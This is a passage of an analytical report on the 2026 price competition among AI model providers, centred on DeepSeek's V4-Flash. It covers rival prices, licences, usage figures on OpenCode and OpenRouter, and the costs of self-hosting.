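DeepSeek had set off a price war once before. On 6 May 2024 it released V2, an earlier open-weights model, at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, far less than most Chinese companies charged. Within a week Zhipu, now called Z.AI, cut the price of one of its models from 5 yuan to 1. On 15 May ByteDance announced an input price of 0.8 yuan for its main Doubao model. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5, and a few hours later Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent did the same with a small model the next day. In July Liang told a Chinese interviewer that he hadn't expected such a reaction, and that DeepSeek had simply worked out its costs and added a modest profit. V4-Flash went on sale in 2026 at the same prices as V2.

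### The Chinese cuts of May and June 2026

AI companies had been raising prices earlier in 2026, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). That changed in late May, when DeepSeek made its 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent. The phone maker Xiaomi announced its own permanent cut the same month, according to Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Jiang reported that DeepSeek's discount also forced ByteDance and Tencent to cut prices.

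Some of these cuts had little to do with V4-Flash. ByteDance's was for video: on 16 June it released Seedance 2.0 mini, which charges 23 yuan per million tokens to turn pictures into video and 14 yuan to rework existing video. From 15 June, Tencent halved its prices for input, output and cached input on MiniMax-M3, another company's model that it resells through its cloud. At the end of July, MiniMax-M3 still cost about ten times as much per task as V4-Flash, so even at half price it was far more expensive.

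Zhou puts the largest Chinese price cuts in the six months to November at 99%. Such a percentage can overstate customers' savings if the cut applies only to cached input, as DeepSeek's did in April.

*AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) cited analysts who thought companies were offering discounts to gain market share. The analysts expected prices to keep falling because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. Two weeks later, DeepSeek announced its peak-hour surcharge.

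### OpenAI cuts its cheapest model by 80%

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest price cut of the summer among direct competitors of V4-Flash. On 30 July, OpenAI lowered Luna's price from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. It also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the family, by 20%, to $2 for input and $12 for output. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at $5 and $30, but customers could now pay double for up to 2.5 times the speed.

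Much of the news of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 price cut reached China on 31 July, so Sina's *头部大模型力拼“降价开源” 企业级AI部署有望加快* (2026) lists the cut on the same day as the V4-Flash release. OpenAI can hardly have been reacting to that release, but the April preview of V4-Flash had already been on sale at the same price for three months. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that cheaper Chinese open-weights models were putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

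OpenAI gave a different reason in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), saying it was passing on savings from more efficient models and servers. Sol had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving by 20%. Its experiments had also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those two gains are separate and both apply to Luna, they lower its cost by about 30%. The rest of the 80% price cut must have come from savings OpenAI didn't quantify, or from a smaller profit.

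The sizes of the cuts also suggest that competition drove them. The price of the model with the cheapest Chinese rivals fell by 80%, that of the middle model by 20%, and that of the best model not at all. Savings shared across the family would probably have produced more even cuts. OpenAI's announcement compares Luna with Claude Fable 5 and doesn't mention DeepSeek. OpenAI says Luna beat Fable 5 on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam at almost 99% lower cost per task.

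On 21 August OpenAI cut Sol's price to $4 for input and $20 for output, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). If Sol used the same number of tokens as before, its cost per task fell from $1.86 to between $1.24 and $1.49. DeepSeek had also raised its prices four days earlier, so Sol now cost 11 to 14 times as much per task as V4-Flash at peak and 23 to 27 times as much off-peak, down from 62 times at the beginning of the month. The new price was promotional, and OpenAI committed to it only until 21 November.

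Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-range model. Customers who moved to Sonnet 5 could still pay more. Artificial Analysis had found in June that it cost $2.29 per task, twice as much as its predecessor, although token prices were unchanged. According to the Chinese business site TMTPost, the whole increase came from the model using more tokens.

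### Stronger models at higher prices

Z.AI, Moonshot and Alibaba sold models that cost far more than V4-Flash. 凤凰AI研究院's *中国AI闪电战* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report of 4 August, describes a "DeepSeek death zone" on Artificial Analysis's chart of score against cost. A model is in the zone if V4-Flash scores at least as high and costs less. Companies in the middle of the market could get out by cutting prices or building a better model, and these three chose to build better models.

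Z.AI and Moonshot had set their prices before V4-Flash came out. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Z.AI's GLM-5.2 at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. When GLM-5.2 came out, it was the highest-scoring open-weights model on the Intelligence Index. Its 11-point lead over the April preview of V4-Flash made the price easy to justify, but on 31 July that lead shrank to one point. Willison (2026) included GLM-5.2 among models costing between 40 cents and $3 per task, so customers were paying at least 13 times as much as for V4-Flash to get a score one point higher.

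Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July at $3 for input and $15 for output, the same prices that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. K3 scored 57, seven points more than V4-Flash, and cost 86 cents per task. NVIDIA lists K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. K3 has eight times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, but its output price is 54 times as high, so computation per token explains only part of the price difference. Zhou writes that at least one Chinese lab is betting that a leading model should command a leading price, a description that fits Moonshot.

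Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, the day of the Reuters report. The model cost $2 for new input, $0.25 for cached input and $6 for output, and scored 58 on the Index, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It also came first on the banking test with 51.3%, compared with 31% for V4-Flash. For a company that wants an agent to change customers' accounts, that difference could easily matter more than the price.

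Alibaba also offered Qwen3.8-27B for customers who didn't want to pay $6. It had less than a tenth as many parameters as V4-Flash but scored 52 on the Index in mid-August, the same as V4-Flash and Luna.

### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot put K3's weights online on 27 July but restricted who can sell access to them. A company that offers models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates had combined revenue from all sources of more than $20 million over any 12 months (clause quoted in Willison, 2026).

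Interconnected calls that limit "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Smaller companies are exempt, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, and a commenter on Hugging Face put the cost of suitable hardware at around $1 million. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run the model themselves.

In return for permission, Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 30% of their K3 revenue, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The article added that a deal could bring the cloud companies extra scrutiny from Washington. Moonshot had reportedly signed similar agreements with smaller platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International confirmed in July that it had one.

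A revenue share limits how far hosts can undercut a model's maker. If serving a million output tokens cost a host $7, it would have to charge $10 to break even after paying Moonshot 30%. V4-Flash's MIT licence requires no payment, and DeepInfra offered the model for about a third less than DeepSeek on the day it came out.

On 27 July, seven companies offered K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. Commenters on Hugging Face blamed the licence for the lack of competition. They may be right, but hosts sometimes match the maker's price when they don't have to, as SiliconFlow did with V4-Flash. Seven offers on the first day are also weak evidence of where prices will settle.

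NVIDIA's catalogue still lists K3's licence as "Modified MIT", the name Moonshot used for its earlier models' licences, so anyone who relies on that label could miss the clause.

### Two small models on 26 August

Nine days after DeepSeek's price rise, Alibaba and Z.AI each released a small model that competed directly with V4-Flash.

Alibaba priced Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at $0.16 for input and $0.47 for output, more than V4-Flash cost in July but nearly 30% less than DeepSeek's new off-peak prices. The Qwen model uses 6 billion parameters per token, less than half as many as V4-Flash. SemiAnalysis warns that the advertised size of 125 billion covers only the main model. A lookup table adds 51 billion, and a module for drafting tokens adds 4 billion. The table needs memory but hardly any computation, so it matters much more to a company choosing hardware than to one paying by the token.

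The licence is stricter than K3's in one respect. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models, whatever its revenue, or sells an AI assistant for coding or office work. Companies may use the model internally without one. A start-up building a coding tool could therefore use V4-Flash freely but would have to negotiate with Alibaba before using Qwen's model.

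In the week that DeepSeek raised its prices, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, free of charge and with no developer named. Users soon guessed that Z.AI had made it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). A week later, on 26 August, Z.AI confirmed this and published the model's weights as GLM-5.3-Flash (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) gives the date in China, 27 August). Z.AI said it had wanted feedback from users. The free week also attracted developers just as DeepSeek became more expensive, though there is no evidence that Z.AI chose the date for that reason.

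Z.AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports a score of 57 on version 4.1.1 of the Index, at a discounted price of 4.5 cents per task. V4-Flash scored 52 on that version and cost about 11 cents per task at peak and 5.5 cents off-peak. Because GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher for less money, V4-Flash from DeepSeek's own API lost the place on the Pareto frontier that it had held in July. At its launch price of 3 cents per task, V4-Flash would have kept that place because it would still have been cheaper than GLM-5.3-Flash.

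### The rivals side by side

Prices are in dollars per million tokens. Unless the table gives another date, they are those at release.

| Model | Maker and date | Parameters (active) | Input / output | Licence | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek, 31 July | 284 billion (13 billion) | $0.14 / $0.28 | MIT | 3¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, cut 30 July | Not disclosed | $0.20 / $1.20 | Closed | 5¢ |
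| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI, cut 30 July | Not disclosed | $2 / $12 | Closed | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, cut 21 August | Not disclosed | $4 / $20 | Closed | $1.86 before the cut |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI, June–July | 753 billion (40 billion) | $1.40 / $4.40 | MIT | 40¢ or more |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, 16 July | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $3 / $15 | Own; most hosts need an agreement | 86¢ |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba, 3 August | – | $2 / $6 | Own | – |
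| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba, 26 August | 176 billion (6 billion) | $0.16 / $0.47 | Own; all hosts need an agreement | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.AI, 26 August | 320 billion (18 billion) | $0.15 / $0.50 (December) | Open weights | 4.5¢ with discount |

The costs per task come from versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 of the Index, which are close enough for a rough comparison.

### How far it was a price war

The label fits May and June, when DeepSeek cut its prices and several other Chinese companies followed. It also fits Luna. It is misleading for the rest of the summer, because the three strongest Chinese models launched at 10 to 21 times V4-Flash's input price and 16 to 54 times its output price.

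Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, reported on 7 August that leading Chinese developers were moving away from aggressive price competition and towards higher prices and licences that bring in money. DeepSeek had warned of its own large price increase the day before.

The small models released after that increase didn't return to July's prices. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at off-peak hours all cost $0.15 or $0.16 for input and between $0.47 and $0.60 for output. New input cost about the same as it had with V4-Flash at launch, and output cost about twice as much. If the price war had still been intensifying, at least one of the three would probably have cost less than $0.28 for output.

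### What state media said

China's Price Law forbids companies from selling below cost to drive out competitors. Since 2025 the government has also campaigned against "involution", its term for ruinous competition, in industries such as solar panels and electric cars.

State media was more relaxed about cheap AI. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, attributed the June cuts to savings from better technology and to stronger competition. It also quoted an unnamed industry insider as saying that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity. That is hard to reconcile with the reported gross margin of 82.9% on DeepSeek's API sales, which implies that revenue was nearly six times all direct costs, including electricity. The remark would make more sense if the insider meant only cached input, which cost V4-Flash customers 0.02 yuan per million tokens.

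Xinhua, the state news agency, was warier of the American cuts. *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026), which it published in Korean on 22 August, cited an industry view that OpenAI was using its scale to raise barriers to entry and squeeze rivals that rent their computing power and don't yet make a profit. Xinhua praised K3's licence as an innovative attempt to reshape the rules of the industry. It quoted no regulator and didn't mention selling below cost.

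### What companies said about chips

US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The shortage pushed Chinese companies to build models that need little computation, which let them charge low prices, but it also left them without enough capacity to keep prices low when demand rose.

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum in early 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). The company therefore concentrated on research and efficiency.

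Z.AI responded by serving every Ox Alpha request on Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*. The company says each chip has relatively little computing power and memory, so it wrote its own serving software and spread the work over tens of thousands of them. It says the new software tripled performance on the same hardware and brought the cost per token to about that of mainstream Nvidia chips, but it gave no cost figures. If the claim is right, export controls will do less to keep Chinese prices high than they did in the summer of 2026.

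Even so, Z.AI seems to be short of capacity during the day. Its coding subscription now gives customers a fixed number of points, and calls made off-peak or at weekends use half as many. DeepSeek's peak prices are also twice its off-peak prices.

### Prices in December 2026

By the end of the year, the small models' prices differed little for new input but a great deal for cached input. The table shows what the 50-call agent session used earlier would cost under each price list. For the two OpenAI models, the figures assume the company's usual 90% discount on cached input and exclude its storage premium.

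| Model | Date of the prices | New input | Cached input | Output | 50-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, DeepSeek | Launch | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | 4.0¢ |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | September | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 5.8¢ |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | September | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 11.5¢ |
| V4-Flash, typical other host | November | $0.14 | $0.028 | $0.28 | 12.4¢ |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | December | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | 14.3¢ |
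| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 15.0¢ |
| GLM-5.2 | Summer | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $1.25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | $1.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $2.80 |

For this kind of work, DeepSeek's own API was still the cheapest in the table, even at peak. The ranking assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is never quite true. GLM-5.3-Flash did better on the Index in August than in this table, perhaps because it used fewer tokens or because Z.AI's discount was large.

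Z.AI's higher price for cached input may be partly due to its model's design. The company acknowledges that the model's KV cache is still slightly larger per layer than V4-Flash's.

On 1 December Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* gave the model a score of 28 on version 5.0.2 of the Index, at 58 cents per task. That is five points more than the official V4-Pro scored on the previous version, at a third of the cost. The run used 9.74 billion input tokens and 124 million output tokens, a ratio of nearly 80 to 1. At Z.AI's prices the output cost $62, and the input would have cost $292 even if all of it had been cached. The same cached input would have cost $29 at V4.1-Flash's off-peak price.

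GLM-5.3-Flash is also slow, taking about 43 minutes per task, compared with a median of 14 for open-weights models of similar size. The same page lists 22 hosts, so customers who find Z.AI's own service too slow can try another.

American companies have also begun competing on the price of cached input. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input, but its cached input costs $0.20, less than the $0.25 Alibaba charged for Qwen3.8-Max in August.

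## What customers did and what it meant for dearer models

Developers who pay by the token switched to V4-Flash within days of its release, and many left within weeks. Business spending seems to have shifted much less. Most of the usage figures come from OpenRouter, which serves all kinds of software, and OpenCode, which sells access to a small selection of models for its own coding agent.

### OpenCode from June to November

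In mid-June the April preview handled about 7.2 trillion tokens a week on OpenCode's subscription plan, according to OpenCode's *Model Data*. On 1 August, the day after the official release, V4-Flash handled 8 trillion tokens on the platform in a single day. In *DeepSeek模型单日吞下8万亿Token，OpenAI打折追赶*, 吕 (2026) traced that figure to a post in which OpenCode said that 5 trillion came from free trials and 3 trillion from paying developers.

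V4-Flash's use on OpenCode reportedly rose from about 3 trillion to 18 trillion tokens a day in two weeks. But the 3 trillion matches the paid part of the 1 August total of 8 trillion. If the first figure counts only paid use and the second includes free use, total use slightly more than doubled, rather than rising sixfold.

The fall is easier to check because OpenCode publishes daily figures for all of DeepSeek's models combined. The table also includes the early August figures for V4-Flash alone and one figure for V4.1-Flash alone from OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026).

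| Date | Tokens that day | Users that day | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 8 trillion | – | V4-Flash came out the day before |
| Mid-August | 18 trillion (reported) | – | Last days of the launch price |
| 31 August | 4.8 trillion | 119,000 | Two weeks of higher prices |
| 6 September | 3.1 trillion | 72,000 | A Sunday, and the lowest point |
| 10 September | 6.6 trillion | 119,000 | V4.1-Flash came out |
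| 17 September | 12 trillion | 140,000 | – |
| 27 September | 5.2 trillion | 71,000 | – |
| 20 October | 20 trillion | 159,000 | – |
| 3 November | 27 trillion | 180,000 | – |

By the end of August, use had fallen by nearly three quarters from its reported peak. Use passed that peak in October, although V4.1-Flash's output cost at least twice as much as V4-Flash's had at launch. V4.1-Flash was still far ahead of other models on 20 November. OpenCode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* (2026) gives the model's recent volume, apparently for one week, as 168 trillion tokens, eight times that of the runner-up, Tencent's Hy4-Flash.

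### Why use fell after the price rise

Even if nobody had decided to leave over the higher price, the terms of OpenCode's subscription would have reduced use. The plan costs $10 a month and covered up to $60 of use at list prices. When DeepSeek's new prices took effect, OpenCode halved the V4-Flash allowance to $30, then restored it the next day after an outcry, according to Haimaker, which also sells access to models. At launch prices, $60 paid for about 1,500 of the 50-call agent sessions described earlier. At the new prices, it paid for about 730 off-peak or 365 at peak. Subscribers who used their full allowance therefore had to cut back by at least half. Others had trouble using up even the reduced limits.

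Competition from a free model probably mattered too. Ox Alpha, which Z.AI offered anonymously and for free that month, reportedly processed 44 trillion tokens in six days, or more than 7 trillion a day. On 10 September the same model, by then called GLM-5.3-Flash, processed 0.6 trillion tokens on OpenCode. The 44 trillion may include other platforms, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

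Daily use of V4.1-Flash also fell by about half in late September, from 8.9 trillion tokens on 21 September to 4.6 trillion on 25 September, although DeepSeek's prices hadn't changed. OpenCode's temporary $60 allowance for the model had ended on 20 September, and its standard allowance was $15, according to DoNews' *OpenCode 将 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 额度永久提升至60美元*, an automatically written brief. OpenCode made the $60 allowance permanent on 25 September, but use took another two weeks to recover. During that time, the combined volume of models outside the nine that OpenCode lists separately rose from about 5 trillion to 12 trillion tokens a day, and use of V4.1-Flash picked up as that volume fell. The smaller allowance may have started the decline, but a rival offer better explains why it lasted so long.

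### What token counts leave out

These swings are good evidence that developers on such platforms switch models easily. Changing models in a coding tool takes only a moment, and OpenCode's retention figures suggest that many people do it often. In early November, 73% of V4.1-Flash's users used it again the following week, compared with 65% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 64% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Some of those who didn't return may not have been coding that week.

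A model's volume can also fall sharply within a day or two. Tencent's Hy3 went from 659 billion tokens on 29 August to 37 billion two days later, according to OpenCode (2026). A version of Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 5.3 trillion tokens to 1.2 trillion between 16 and 17 October and lost two thirds of its users. OpenCode gives no reason for either fall, but the end of a free or discounted offer would be the most likely cause.

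Tokens are a poor measure of the number of customers. The shares below are for 3 November. Someone who used two models that day probably counts twice in the user total.

| Model | Share of OpenCode's tokens | Share of its users | Tokens per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash | 84% | 45% | 150 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.6% | 12% | 4 million |

The average V4.1-Flash user consumed nearly 40 times as many tokens as the average Luna user. OpenCode counts cached tokens the same as new ones, so an agent that rereads a long history all day adds a huge number of tokens to the total. DeepSeek's growth in the autumn came mainly from heavier use per user. Between 31 August and 3 November, its daily tokens rose more than fivefold, while its daily users rose by only half.

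The link between tokens and revenue is weaker still. A trillion tokens in the same mix as the 50-call session would earn DeepSeek about $16,500 at V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices and OpenAI about $800,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's August prices. On one gateway that businesses use to reach many models, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1%.

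Platform figures also miss customers who buy directly from a laboratory. On OpenRouter, the two versions of V4-Flash handled 11.31 trillion tokens between 3 and 7 August, compared with 3.54 trillion for GPT-5.6 Luna. Lv (2026), in *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*, concluded that OpenAI's price cut had failed to stop developers leaving, but noted that the count excludes calls made directly to OpenAI. This omission seriously weakens the conclusion, because a company that uses only OpenAI's models has little reason to go through OpenRouter.

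DeepSeek also serves many users directly. According to Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, the company reported about 92 trillion tokens a day from 1.54 million users of its own Harness on 4 November. That is more than three times what V4.1-Flash handled on OpenCode the day before, though nobody outside DeepSeek has audited the figure.

Large companies are probably underrepresented on both platforms. VentureBeat pointed out in May that small teams could start using DeepSeek's V4 models immediately because they didn't have months-long security reviews. A bank that began such a review when V4-Flash came out might not have finished before DeepSeek replaced the model.

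### Whether DeepSeek overtook Claude

Xiaoyin Qu, founder of the AI start-up Tycoon, predicted in early August that V4-Flash would replace Claude as the market leader because it was cheaper and faster and made better use of its cache. Shen (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'*, quoted her prediction and also quoted a user who had spent $0.31 on a day of difficult tasks with V4-Flash and $35 on similar work with Kimi K3 and other models in its price range.

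V4-Flash was already first on OpenRouter by tokens. Chinese models as a group had been ahead of American ones there for 14 weeks, according to Wallstreetcn's *Over 7 Trillion! DeepSeek V4 Flash Tops Global Weekly Usage* (2026). V4.1-Flash also led on OpenCode from mid-October into early November and was still first on 20 November.

The pattern is completely different for published code. Amplifying counts the commits (saved changes) and pull requests (proposed changes) on public GitHub pages that it can attribute to a coding agent. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 77% of 136.1 million to Anthropic's Claude Code on 28 August. Amplifying put Claude Code's share at 83% of 225.8 million on 1 December. If the totals are cumulative, as they appear to be, Claude Code produced about 92% of the commits and pull requests added in those three months.

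This measure is also biased, because it misses private code and any agent that leaves no mark on its work, and it counts different units for different agents. Developers can also connect Claude Code to other companies' models. Still, a mass departure from Claude should have lowered Claude Code's share, but it rose.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by the end of May, about a hundred times the figure unnamed sources gave for DeepSeek's API in July. DeepSeek's reported 92 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $550 million a year at off-peak prices, if every user paid and the mix of tokens resembled that of the 50-call session. Qu's prediction therefore came true for tokens on two platforms popular with cost-conscious developers, but it was far from true for revenue.

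### Whether the American laboratories lost their pricing power

Kai-Fu Lee, who chairs the Chinese AI company 01.AI, told Bloomberg that OpenAI and Anthropic would have made a fortune if not for Chinese open models, but that customers now had a much cheaper alternative. The Chinese account of that report, *中国AI闪电战*, also argued that cheap models were breaking down the pricing power behind both companies' plans to go public at a value of at least $1 trillion each.

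Axios wrote at the time that Anthropic was betting developers would pay extra for safety and precision. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to cheap rivals differently, saying that enough usage would pay for training new models even at modest margins.

Several things support Lee. By mid-August OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing cheaper models to keep cost-conscious customers, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. OpenAI cut the price of Sol and gave free users unlimited text chats with Luna. By December Anthropic's discount on cached input for Claude Fable 5.2 nearly matched the discount that had set DeepSeek apart in July.

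Even so, Anthropic was charging more than 50 times as much for new input to Fable 5.2 as V4.1-Flash cost off-peak. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's close valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That valuation reflects investors' expectations and doesn't prove that Anthropic's margins held up, but it does show that investors were still willing to buy the shares after four months of very cheap competition.

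Billing records suggest that buyers were sensitive to price, but that many responded by choosing a different Claude model. Willison (2026) reproduced July figures from Ramp, a payment-card company that estimates AI model use from the bills of 70,000 businesses. Those businesses spent three and a half times as much on Claude Opus 4.8 as on the more expensive Fable 5, which Willison took as a sign that Fable's cost had put customers off. They also spent more than twice as much on the older Sonnet 4.6 as on its successor, Sonnet 5. The figures predate the official V4-Flash, so they can't show how many customers left Anthropic in August.

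OpenAI may also have cut prices because of the lower serving costs it reported, but the overall pattern supports a limited version of Lee's view. Competition forced prices down for small models and repeated input, where buyers had close substitutes, but had much less effect on prices for the most capable models.

### Models below the "kill line"

Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences described to Global Times a popular idea that OpenAI's Codex and Claude set the upper limit of performance, while DeepSeek sets a "kill line". Models below that line, in the "DeepSeek death zone" of the Bloomberg report, would be uncompetitive for many kinds of work.

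At the end of July, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 scored no better than V4-Flash and cost about ten times as much per task. Both had been among the 18 most used models on OpenCode's subscription plan in June, and neither was in the top 18 for the whole platform in early November. That fits the prediction, but it would probably have happened anyway. Kimi K2.6 had already lost 39% of its volume in a single week in June, and the makers of both models had since released newer ones. Every model on the June list except V4-Pro was missing from the November list, including V4-Flash.

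V4-Pro also fits the theory poorly. By autumn it cost more than V4.1-Flash and appeared weaker on the Intelligence Index, though the scores come from slightly different versions. About 9,400 people a day were still using it on OpenCode at the start of November. It may have done some of their work better, or they may not have got round to switching. Models below the line lost most of their volume, but they could keep some customers for months.

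### Whether the value moved to cloud companies

In a research note of 5 August, the investment bank Haitong International advised caution about companies that make models. It expected the price war to weaken their pricing power, and closed models to keep a premium only for complex reasoning, highly reliable code and critical tasks. It preferred cloud platforms and the makers of chips, servers and networks, because it thought cheaper models would increase use so much that total demand for computing would rise.

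On OpenCode, the average DeepSeek user's daily tokens nearly quadrupled between the end of August and early November. Chinese models' volume on OpenRouter grew sevenfold between March and August, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. DeepSeek's August price rise is also consistent with rising use, since its most likely cause was a shortage of computing power.

More volume doesn't guarantee that a platform earns more. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5% of what customers spend, so the shift to cheap models cut its income per token by about 60%, and it needed two and a half times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Its revenue was still growing by 29% a month, and Haimaker reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it for more than $7 billion, 5.4 times its valuation three months earlier. OpenRouter is a middleman with no data centres to fill,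 so this is stronger evidence for Haitong's argument about the need to manage many models than for its argument about infrastructure.

Haitong was less convincing about model makers. Anthropic's valuation is hard to reconcile with value moving away from them. Some Chinese developers had pricing power too. Lv cites Kaiyuan Securities figures showing that Z.AI raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 while its call volume grew by 400%. When demand exceeds the supply of chips, a company with a good model and the capacity to serve it can charge more, and so can the company that rents out the machines.

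## Where to run the model and what to check first

DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its own API on 10 September 2026. A company that wants the model now has to use another provider's servers or run the public weights itself. A company willing to use the successor, V4.1-Flash, can still use DeepSeek's API.

| | DeepSeek's API | Another host | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1-Flash, October version | V4-Flash, where the host still lists it | Whichever version the company downloaded |
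| Price basis | Per token, prepaid, doubled at peak hours | Per token or for reserved capacity | Hardware, electricity and staff |
| Who receives the text | DeepSeek, in China | The host | Nobody outside the company |
| Availability | Until DeepSeek replaces the model | Until the host retires it | As long as the company keeps the files |

### DeepSeek's own API

DeepSeek charges the least for cached input and also offers its newest model. V4.1-Flash scored 40 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 35 for V4-Flash, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) by Yotta Labs, a company that rents out chips and sells access to models.

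Customers pay in advance, and DeepSeek deducts the cost of each request from their balance. DeepSeek reserves the right to change its prices and recommends topping up according to actual use. That is good advice, because $1,000 would have paid for about 25,000 of the 50-call agent sessions before the August price rise but only about 12,000 afterwards, even at off-peak prices.

On 13 November DeepSeek added functions from its chatbot app to the API, including web search with citations and the ability to read PDF and Office files. Customers who use another host may have to build or buy these functions separately.

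Price alone is no longer enough reason to choose DeepSeek. Since 22 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has cost $0.10 for new input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. If Luna used the same number of tokens, the 50-call session would cost 7.0 cents, compared with 5.8 cents for V4.1-Flash off-peak and 11.5 cents at peak.

### Another company's servers

Microsoft offers V4-Flash in Foundry, its catalogue of AI models, and keeps it at the 31 July version. Microsoft manages the service itself, so customers need no contract with DeepSeek. They can pay as they go or reserve capacity, which they can later move to another model.

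Microsoft limits each response, including reasoning, to 128,000 output tokens, a third of what DeepSeek allowed. A very long task at maximum effort could hit that limit. Microsoft still labels the model "Preview", which is a good reason to ask for a retirement date and data terms in writing. Because Azure offered V4-Pro without caching, an agent developer should confirm that V4-Flash gets a discount on cached input.

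Smaller hosts differ more in price. Doubleword charges less the longer a customer can wait, down to $0.05 for new input on overnight work. That price suits a large batch of separate documents better than an agent. An agent needs each answer before it can send the next request, so a 50-call session would last 50 days if every call took the full 24 hours.

Yotta Labs charges $0.33 for input and $0.99 for output, with no peak hours and no separate price for cached input. The flat rate is easy to budget for, but the 50-call session would cost $1.19 there, nearly ten times the 12.4 cents at a typical host.

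Hosts withdraw models too. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Pro* gives 30 October 2026 as the retirement date for the V4-Pro preview and recommends the August version instead. Requests for the old model now fail, which is inconvenient but lets customers notice the change.

### The licence and the hardware

The MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and resell V4-Flash without paying DeepSeek, as long as copies include the copyright and licence notice. The model comes with no warranty. Some distributors add their own conditions. NVIDIA's trial service for V4-Flash, for example, has separate terms, which a company should check before building a product on it.

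The 167-gigabyte download must fit entirely in the chips' memory for the model to run at normal speed. Two Nvidia H200 chips have 282 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 115 for the KV cache and other working data. If 80 of those are free for the cache, it can hold roughly 100 to 190 agent histories of 118,000 tokens each, depending on the storage format. Four of the older H100 chips, with 320 gigabytes in total, would also work. Nvidia lists vLLM and SGLang, both free, as software for running the model on Linux.

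A machine of this size can't run the successor, V4.1-Flash, which takes up about 510 gigabytes. Yotta Labs recommends a server with eight chips for it. A company that buys two H200s is therefore limited to V4-Flash or other models that fit, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

### When owning costs less than paying per token

Owning a machine costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, so it pays only above a certain volume:

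$$V^* = \frac{F}{p}$$

Here *F* is the machine's daily cost, *p* is what a host would charge per million tokens, and *V\** is the break-even volume in millions of tokens per day.

The costs in this example are assumed. A server with two H200s costs $88,000 and lasts four years, which works out to $60 a day. Electricity, space and repairs cost another $30 a day. An engineer earning $150,000 a year spends a fifth of their time on it, which adds about $80 a day. The total is $170 a day. The server runs 50-call agent sessions, each with 3.5 million tokens, most of them cached.

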